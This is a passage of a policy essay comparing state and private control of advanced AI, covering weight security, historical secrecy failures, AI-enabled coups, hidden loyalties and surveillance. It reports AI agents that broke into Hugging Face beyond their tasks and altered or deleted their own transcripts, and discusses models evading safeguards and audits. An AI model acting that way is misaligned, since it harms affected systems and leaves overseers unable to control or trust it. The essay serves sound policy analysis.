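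The two governments could start with a rule that is much easier to check. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could enforce such a rule on its own companies, and outsiders could test the models once they were on sale. The rule wouldn't cover models that a laboratory or an army kept to itself.

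## Security, secrecy and the record of state-run dangerous technologies

A slowdown would not last long if one country could copy the other's best model. Some people who favour a state AI programme think only a government could guard the weights well enough. "Security" in this argument can mean keeping outsiders from taking a model or keeping the model from doing harm, and a measure that strengthens one can weaken the other.

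| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the data centre off from the internet | The weights are harder to get out | The model would also find it harder to escape |
| Letting only a few dozen people work with the weights | Spies have fewer people to bribe or impersonate | Fewer people might notice strange behaviour |
| Classifying the model | Rivals learn less about it | Independent testers can't examine it |
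| Publishing test results | Attackers may learn something useful | Other developers can look for the same fault |

Classification can also limit what government testers share. Before officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, the centre could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts think such sharing is unlikely to continue if security agencies gain more control, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

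Secrecy also makes it harder to check the government's tests of AI models, so if the tests are weak, only the people who run them may know. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they have revealed very little about how they test frontier models.

### Can only a state protect a model from another state?

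RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting model weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
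| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

The leading states can each run the standard operations in level 4 more than 100 times a year. If each such operation had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, a state that tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

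OpenAI and Anthropic are well short of level 5. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported in December 2026 that both were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its defences were not good enough against state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

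The argument for state control has three premises:

1. The most capable states can use methods that ordinary criminals can't, such as large stocks of unknown software flaws, planted employees and tampered hardware.
2. Defending against these methods takes secret intelligence about the attackers, which only a government has.
3. A company won't pay the full price of protection, because isolating its systems slows its research while its rivals carry on.

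The first premise is well supported. The second shows that laboratories need a government's help, but the government can provide it without owning them. Rosen wants officials to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. American arms manufacturers already operate as private companies that follow government rules on secrets and employ staff with clearances.

The third premise is partly right. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. So a company will make some sacrifices for security, but it probably won't pay for level 5 if its competitors don't have to. A law could require the same protection from all of them. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should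 frankly be required to do a lot more". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres.

Even if the weights are secure, the technology can leak in other ways. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that Chinese companies are copying abilities from American models by distillation. A state programme with no outside users would prevent this, but it would have to give up its customers. A later RAND report considers the techniques behind the models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. These techniques are much harder to contain than a file of weights, and thousands of people at private companies already know some of them.

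### Secrets the US government failed to keep

In 2015 the US government announced that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, its human resources agency. They took background-check records on 21.5 million people and fingerprints from 5.6 million. Many of the files listed debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which a spy could use to recruit or blackmail someone. US officials blamed China. The agency's inspector general had criticised its security for years and in 2014 recommended that it consider shutting down some systems.

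This shows how badly a government office can neglect its security, but the office had little in common with a guarded weapons laboratory. The NSA is a fairer test because it specialises in this work. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency has never publicly explained how it lost them. In 2017, attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry and NotPetya. RAND says WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

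The CIA lost hacking tools too. A former employee gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. The agency's own review found that it did not learn of the theft until then, about a year after it happened. If he had quietly given the tools to a foreign government, the CIA might never have found out. An AI laboratory or a government agency could also fail to discover that its model weights had been stolen.

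Even the Manhattan Project, with wartime censorship and guarded sites, failed to keep the design of the plutonium bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed it to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the bomb in 1949.

These cases are a biased sample because the secrets that governments kept successfully are not public. Companies that invest heavily in security, such as Google and Microsoft, have also suffered serious breaches. An agency with clearances and an isolated network would probably still protect model weights better than today's laboratories. But the record gives no reason to expect that government ownership alone would keep out a determined foreign state, and it shows that employees remain a security risk even after government vetting.

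Chinese laboratories have the same problem. RAND cites a news report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. There was little to steal while Chinese companies published their best model weights, but that changes as the companies begin to keep them private.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face published a warning first, and people speculated for days about an outside AI agent before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

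OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, released their own review the same day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Other developers could therefore read two accounts about six weeks after the attack. Anthropic also disclosed the breaches its own models had caused.

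This record is mixed. OpenAI took nearly a week to notice the break-in, but once it knew what had happened, it published quickly and let outsiders investigate. The victim's warning would have made the matter hard to keep quiet. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents stayed within their own networks.

A classified programme would probably have disclosed less. Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack, but it might never have learned who was behind it. Federal agencies must tell Congress about major information security incidents within seven days, and intelligence agencies must inform the committees that oversee them. But other developers wouldn't learn from a secret briefing to legislators that their own agents might do the same thing.

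The US government announced the theft of personnel records about two months after discovering it, partly because it had to warn millions of people. It has said very little about the loss of the NSA's hacking tools, although the agency reportedly warned Microsoft privately, and Microsoft released a fix before the worst attacks. If something went wrong in a classified AI programme, officials would probably act similarly, helping some of those affected but saying as little as possible about the cause.

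### Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely. In a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation and found that the reacting air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the reaction could not sustain itself. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

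A small group in the Manhattan Project decided in secret, on behalf of everyone alive, to proceed with the atomic bomb after considering whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe rejected the idea that there had been any such chance.

The case is evidence that a state project under wartime pressure can take an extreme risk seriously, but it is weaker evidence that such calculations are reliable. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

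Teller and Bethe had a theory that let them calculate, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a new model will try to escape control. Outside criticism is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for the bomb, and a classified programme would get less of it.

The Manhattan Project also shows how fear of a rival can distort decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that several of the Manhattan Project's scientists later blamed their lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. A state AI project could misjudge China's progress in the same way, particularly if the people assessing it also wanted a larger budget for the project.

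### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took hospital records. Some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed the cause in a 1994 paper in *Science*. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had leaked.

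The Soviet Union had an unusually strong reason to lie about its biological weapons programme, since it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. An American AI programme would be legal, and it would operate in a country with a free press and a political opposition. The Soviet case is closer to a secret military AI programme in China, where officials also suppressed early warnings about COVID-19 in Wuhan.

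An AI accident could be easier to hide than the anthrax leak. Meselson's team had graves, wind records and tissue samples that local doctors had saved. Most of the evidence about an AI agent is in logs that its operator controls, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to alter or delete their own transcripts.

### Scott Sagan and the nuclear near-accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to test two theories about dangerous technologies. According to the first, organisations can run them almost without accidents if they train hard, add backups and learn from mistakes. According to the second, serious accidents will eventually happen in systems with many parts that interact quickly and unexpectedly. Sagan expected the US nuclear forces to fit the first theory, but found that the second explained more of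 what had happened.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing a fence and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm was a safety measure, but faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong one, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found that military organisations often failed to learn from such events because the people involved had reasons to hide them or describe them as successes.

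The Pentagon has publicly listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Documents that the journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained show that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" incidents between 1950 and early 1968. The first figure is a number of accidents and the second a number of weapons, and many of the incidents were minor, but the public knew about only a small part of the problem.

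No US weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion in 80 years. That record is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the risk was tiny. A constant risk of 3.7% a year would still have left about a 5% chance of no such explosion in that time.

Sagan's findings apply to AI better than the other two cases do, because an AI agent connected to many computer systems can also cause fast and unexpected chains of events. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model might find ways around its safeguards, and backups that work against random faults may fail together if the model has learned how they work.

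None of this proves that governments handle dangerous technologies worse than companies do. In 1984, a gas leak from a private company's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and manufacturers have hidden evidence that their products were harmful. The clearest difference is that a government can classify its documents, while victims, courts and regulators can often force a company to release its own.

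### Staff, pay and speed

The best US example of safe state management is the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. By its own count, it has logged more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for eight years and controls almost everything to do with the reactors, from design to training. The programme's first director, Hyman Rickover, personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors.

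The Soviet navy also belonged to a state, but in 1961 a reactor on its submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. State ownership therefore can't explain the US Navy's reactor safety record. The American programme seems to have done better because its leaders were technically skilled, stayed for years and could put safety ahead of the schedule. It also improved the same basic kind of reactor for decades, whereas a frontier AI model can be out of date within months.

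The US government's current AI testing body is nothing like this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. A national programme would get far more money and attention, but it would have to recruit quickly. The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Contractors could pay more, as those that run the nuclear weapons laboratories do. The most likely recruits would then be staff from the private AI laboratories, who would bring their skills and many of their habits with them.

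Government purchasing is usually slow. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. But the Manhattan Project built its bombs in about three years, so a government can move quickly in an emergency. Slow purchasing might delay a dangerous model, but it would also delay the defences around it.

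Governments are better at passing on urgent warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would help an AI programme only if someone had noticed the danger, and in July OpenAI took nearly a week to do so.

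### Conditions for a state programme

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't argue for or against a US government project to build AGI. She asks what would make one less dangerous, and her conditions are much stricter than anything the laboratories have adopted:

- Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can also object formally without giving their names.
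- Any technical employee can stop a training run. A longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
- Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, the team presents a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A board of civilian experts must approve it by a supermajority.
- Congress makes the board's decisions binding.
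- One team audits the safety work, and another does nothing but estimate the risk.
- A separate office follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises, including theft of the weights and an attempted coup from within.
- Another team, outside the most secret part of the project, develops ways to verify an international agreement.
- The project limits how far AI systems may speed up its own research, so that people can keep up with them.

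Letting any employee stop a training run could help a saboteur. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk because an AI system might become dangerous very quickly. She would limit the risk by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour.

The safety case is the hardest condition to meet. She compares it with US nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's design to keep the expected frequency of a severe meltdown below one in 10,000 years. Across the roughly 95 US reactors, that limit would allow about one meltdown a century. Nobody can yet calculate a similar figure for an advanced AI model. She concludes that a project following her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

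The most likely reason for a president to start such a project is to beat China, and a president with that aim would not want a board that can stop it. The board's independence would also be fragile. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. It is hard to imagine China creating a board with the legal power to overrule the party leadership.

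### Which conditions could private laboratories meet?

| Condition | Could a regulated private laboratory meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reports on dangerous abilities | Yes, if the law covers models in internal use |
| Emergency stops by staff | Yes, with legal protection against dismissal |
| Safety cases at each stage | As well as a state project could, since the science is missing for both |
| A board with binding powers | Yes, as a regulator outside the company |
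| Audits and separate risk estimates | Yes, with outside auditors who have full access |
| Intelligence on rivals and crisis plans | No, but the government can do this without owning a laboratory |
| Verification of treaties | Partly, since chipmakers and laboratories could help the government |
| Limits on automated research | Yes, though inspectors would find them hard to check |

Nuclear power is a useful precedent for most of the table. Private companies own most American reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor or order it to shut down. An AI regulator with similar powers would need many more experts than CAISI has, and those experts would need security clearances to inspect the best-protected systems.

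Hastings-Woodhouse thinks one important advantage of a single government project is that it could set thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. A regulator could produce much of the same effect by setting the same thresholds for every American laboratory.

Another disadvantage of a state project, which careful design may not remove, is that the people who build the model and the people who judge its safety ultimately answer to the same government. The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until critics persuaded Congress that the two jobs conflicted. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body.

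## Who could abuse control of advanced AI, and who could stop them

Separating the people who build a model from the people who judge it can prevent accidents. It does much less to stop a leader who wants to use the model to seize power. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The worry is that AI will do their work instead. The argument has four premises:

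1. To seize power illegally, or to keep it, a leader needs soldiers, police and officials.
2. Some of them refuse or warn others, and this sometimes stops the attempt.
3. AI systems will be able to do enough of their work.
4. Those systems will obey whoever controls them.

If all four are true, people can no longer check an abuse of power by refusing to take part. Anthropic makes this argument in Claude's constitution (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei likewise argues that needing people holds autocrats back, because people are often unwilling to be completely inhumane.

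Losing this check wouldn't by itself give anyone lasting power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that someone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the other ways of correcting an abuse would fail. In the US these include elections, courts and 50 state governments.

### Testing the premises

History supports the first two premises, with limits. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders didn't carry out orders to drag legislators out, and parliament voted against martial law within about three hours. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The party leadership replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square. Refusal seems to work when many people refuse at once, or when it gives another institution time to act.

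The third premise is closest to being true for surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. The same ratio in the US today would require over 5 million people. A small staff using a language model could do most of the reading and sorting.

AI may take over office work next. Windows on Theory's blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI replaces the staff of the US tax agency, and argues that current models can already do much of the job or nearly can. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into large numbers of political opponents. In 1972 the White House gave the agency's head, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's opponents to investigate, and he refused to act on it. An AI agent that receives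 one file at a time might behave well and still audit an opponent, because it wouldn't know that someone had chosen the name for political reasons.

Soldiers and police are much harder to replace. A drone can kill someone but can't search a house or guard a prison. Amodei repeated in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026) that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He had a reason to emphasise their faults, but no army has publicly shown that it can hold a city without soldiers. Replacing most soldiers and police within a few years seems unlikely unless robots improve very quickly.

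However, a leader doesn't need to replace everyone. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that involves 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure. If AI does most of the planning and only 20 people need to know, the chance falls to 18%. In reality, some people are much more likely than others to expose a plot, but a smaller group is still easier to keep quiet.

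The fourth premise is doubtful today. Models sometimes refuse instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had asked for. A leader who replaced his guards with AI would have to trust it completely, and if it proved unreliable, few people could restrain it. An attempt to seize power with AI would therefore also increase the risk of loss of control.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

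*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over.

| | In a government | In an army | In a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to one leader | A president replaces career officials with agents that answer only to him | Drones and planning systems take orders from one commander | A chief executive replaces staff who might object |
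| Hidden loyalties | Officials secretly have a classified model retrained | A supplier or foreign spy alters a system before it enters service | A few engineers alter a model that the government later buys |
| Exclusive access | Officials keep a model from the public and use it themselves | A cyber unit can break into systems that nobody else can defend | Executives use a powerful model long before its release |

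A president could openly introduce AI systems that are loyal to him, without any sabotage. He could present the change as a way to save money or make officials follow the elected government's policy, and for most tasks it might do both. The danger comes when he gives an illegal order and nobody in the chain of command can refuse it.

A hidden loyalty is harder to create but could affect a country's whole army. If the same altered model ran in thousands of weapons, the person who altered it could take control of all of them at once. The loyalty could also spread to other models, because developers increasingly use existing models to help build new ones. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), testing models from the outside seldom detected the hidden loyalties that researchers had built into them, while checking the training data worked better.

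*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions hacking as another way to gain control of an automated army. A successful hacker could turn the weapons on their owners, whereas an ordinary attack would just disable them. The paper lists three groups who might take over such an army: foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, and leaders already in office.

Exclusive access already exists in a weak form, because laboratories use their models internally before releasing them. A lead of a few months gives little political power if rivals have something almost as good. The same lead would matter far more if AI started to improve itself quickly, because the leader might then have a model that no rival's defences could handle.

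### Comparing the three candidates

| | US administration | Chinese party leadership | Chief executive of a private laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What force do they hold? | About 1.3 million active troops, and federal police | About 2 million active troops, armed police and ordinary police | None, except what their models can do |
| Who can remove them? | Voters, or Congress by impeachment | Other party leaders | Usually the board or shareholders |
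| Who can see what they do? | Congress, courts and journalists, though much is secret | Party inspectors and foreign spies | Staff, and outside evaluators where the company admits them |
| How many rivals do they have? | An opposition party, state governments and other countries | Few at home, several abroad | Several other laboratories, and the state |

The American checks on a president have some force, but less than the law suggests. Removing a president by impeachment takes 67 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56. Congress relies partly on inspectors general to find wrongdoing inside federal agencies, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. But judges have ruled against his administration, and his party has just lost both chambers of Congress.

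In China, the main check on the leader is other powerful people in the party. China removed the presidential term limit in 2018. In October 2025, the party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The expulsions show that Xi Jinping can remove generals, but they also suggest that he doesn't fully trust them and so has a reason to want weapons that can be used without them.

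Of the people who could abuse control of advanced AI, a chief executive starts with the least power. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That threat gave employees practical power over the decision, but it would carry much less weight if AI did most of their work. Some chief executives are also safe from removal by their boards. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

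An AI company's chief executive who wanted to take over a country would have to defeat or deceive its government, whereas a president or party leader would start with the police and the army on their side. A president and a chief executive working together would be more dangerous than either alone, because the company could supply a model with a hidden loyalty and the government could classify the evidence.

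### One model that reads everyone's messages

A model that could read every message in a country could be used to list the people who oppose whoever controls it. Anyone who wanted to abuse a model this way would have to obtain the messages, run the model and act on the list.

Running it would be cheap. If each of 340 million Americans wrote 100 messages a day, each 40 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), a model that cost 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for about $50 million a year. Video would cost more. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million security cameras in the US would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to $300 million after two years. The lower figure assumes that the price keeps falling as it has in the past, and that the government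 could get the footage, much of which belongs to shops and homeowners.

**A US administration** would find it harder to get the messages than to read them. Phone and internet companies hold many of them, but apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To get those, officials would have to break into people's phones or force the app makers to change the apps. The app makers could challenge this in court, and investigators, prosecutors and judges would have to cooperate before anyone on the list went to prison. Officials would need far less help to do lesser harm, such as starting audits or refusing permits.

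Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful. Amodei thinks the Constitution leaves gaps, and gives the example of a government that records everything people say in public and uses AI to work out how loyal they are. These views can be reconciled because the law protects private messages much better than public conversations, so a government looking for a legal way to conduct mass surveillance would probably start with what people say in public.

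A law also helps only if someone finds out that officials have broken it. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under secret court orders. The phone companies handed them over, and the legislators who knew couldn't discuss it in public. The programme became public in 2013 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Two months after the leak, the agency's director said it would cut about 90% of its system administrators and automate much of their work. Automating jobs like his makes another such leak less likely.

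**The Chinese party leadership** could easily get both the messages and a model from Chinese companies. At the same price, reading 1.4 billion people's messages would cost about $200 million a year. The police would still have to act on the list, and they might not be able to if enough people protested at once. In late November 2022, protests against COVID-19 restrictions broke out in several Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. A model that read everyone's messages could help the police find the organisers before such protests began. Apart from the police, only other party leaders could easily intervene.

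**A chief executive** has no right to messages held by other companies and could get them only by hacking, which is a crime. But he has what people type into his own chatbot, which may reveal more than their messages to friends. He couldn't arrest anyone, but he could blackmail people or adjust the chatbot's answers to influence them. Engineers could expose him, the board could dismiss him and the police could arrest him. But if officials asked for the list and he shared it, the police would no longer be a check on him.

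### How people rank the dangers

Amodei ranks the possible abusers in order of severity, according to how much AI and political power they have and whether they have a history of repression:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI, because AI tools need so few people that a government could get around the safeguards against using its army and spies at home.
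3. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the data centres and run models there but mostly can't build frontier models.
4. AI companies, which have expertise and huge numbers of users but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei has a clear interest in this order, which puts companies like his last. His main remedy for the first danger, a ban on selling chips to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. But Amodei ranked democracies second even though the US government was his customer, and weeks later Anthropic gave up Pentagon work rather than drop its limit on domestic surveillance. He admits that it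 is awkward for him to judge AI companies and says they deserve a lot of scrutiny.

His ranking is most convincing for people in China, who already live under the surveillance he describes. The order is less obvious for Americans, because the Chinese government would have to dominate the US before it could rule them, while the US government has police in every state. The chip ban may delay China's strongest models, but it does less to prevent surveillance, because a model that reads messages for $200 million a year doesn't need many advanced chips.

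Other people worry more about companies because nobody elected them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) objects that Claude's constitution puts Anthropic's judgement above everyone else's, though it doesn't rank the dangers. Gilad Abiri thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should decide such matters, including whether armies may use AI to pick bombing targets. He has his own proposal to promote, in which the public would help write the rules for training AI, and he teaches at Peking University, a state institution.

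Abiri's best evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI model. The resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and a model trained on it was less biased on nine social measures and just as capable. The experiment suggests that public input is practical, but the partial overlap doesn't show a deep conflict between the public and the company, since two lists can differ without contradicting each other.

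The Pentagon, which also cited elections to support its position, wanted to use Claude without limits. Senator Sanders, who wants the public to own half of each large AI company, has built much of his career on opposing corporate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* has three authors, and two of them, Davidson and Hadshar, work at Forethought, which studies such risks and would get less attention if they seemed small.

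An election gives a government a right to rule that no company has. That is a much stronger reason to let the government make the rules for AI than to assume it is less likely than a company to break them. Being elected doesn't make a government less able to abuse AI, and an elected leader who planned to ignore the next election would be one of the most dangerous people to control it.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

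Seizing power has historically required many people's cooperation. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to take part, even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account. It must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, but in less flagrant cases it has to use its judgement.

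This could restore some of the check that automation removes, but it has several weaknesses:

- The constitution covers Anthropic's general models. According to Abiri, the company told *TIME* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it.
- Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.
- A leader can split an illegal plan into harmless-looking tasks, as in the example of the tax agency.
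- Claude is meant only to refuse. The absolute rule doesn't tell it to warn anyone, which is what stopped some human plots.

Telling models to report suspicious orders would address the last weakness, but the models would then act against their operators on their own judgement, which could be wrong.

Critics can reply that such refusals are the vendor's veto in another form. Anthropic couldn't keep its limits in the Pentagon contract, so it would put them in the model, where the Pentagon can't negotiate over them. An article in Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write a "constitution". The objection is strongest in a disputed election, when both sides claim to be the lawful government. A model that refused one side's orders would help the other because of values a company wrote.

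An AI model's refusal usually doesn't block a government order, because people can still carry it out themselves if they think it is legal. The government is then in the same position as before it had AI. But if the government has already dismissed the people who knew how to do the work, the model's refusal can stop the order from being carried out.

The objection is also weaker when the model refuses only what the law already forbids. US soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and this is not usually seen as giving them a veto. Claude's constitution goes further by letting Claude consider the purpose of checks and balances even where no law requires them. Congress could settle much of this by passing a statute that lists orders every military model must refuse, such as firing on peaceful protesters or detaining legislators to prevent a vote. Developers would then be carrying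 out the law instead of their own policy. The statute would also protect them from the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate".

### Records, several suppliers and shared control

A law like that needs **records**, because officials could otherwise retrain the model secretly. It could require the government to log every important instruction to a military or police model and every change to its weights, and to keep a copy with a court or Congress. Judges and legislators with clearances could inspect the classified parts. The copy has to be outside the executive's control, because an official who can order an abuse can probably also order the records deleted. Records work best against people who fear being caught, and do little to stop a leader who expects to control the courts before anyone reads the records.

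Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against hidden loyalties. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's drones, someone who had secretly altered one company's model would control only a quarter of the drones and have to fight the rest. This defence fails if all four companies build on the same open-weight model. It also doesn't help against a president who lawfully commands all the drones. This is the main reason that having several laboratories protects better against a chief executive than against a head of state.

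**Shared control** is meant to keep any one person from having sole command. Amodei worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army by themselves. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee such weapons directly. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

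US nuclear weapons show how shared control can fall short. Launching a missile from an underground control centre takes at least two officers, which protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president, who can order the launch alone. Congress could require a judge's approval before the military used AI weapons inside the US, where there is usually time to ask. The same requirement in a foreign war would be too slow for many defensive uses.

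These safeguards all need an institution that the leader doesn't control, so they suit the US much better than China. The most realistic version of shared control in China would require several senior leaders to approve the use of AI weapons at home. The public would still have no say, but the other leaders would have a selfish reason to want this arrangement, because it would protect them from Xi or a successor.
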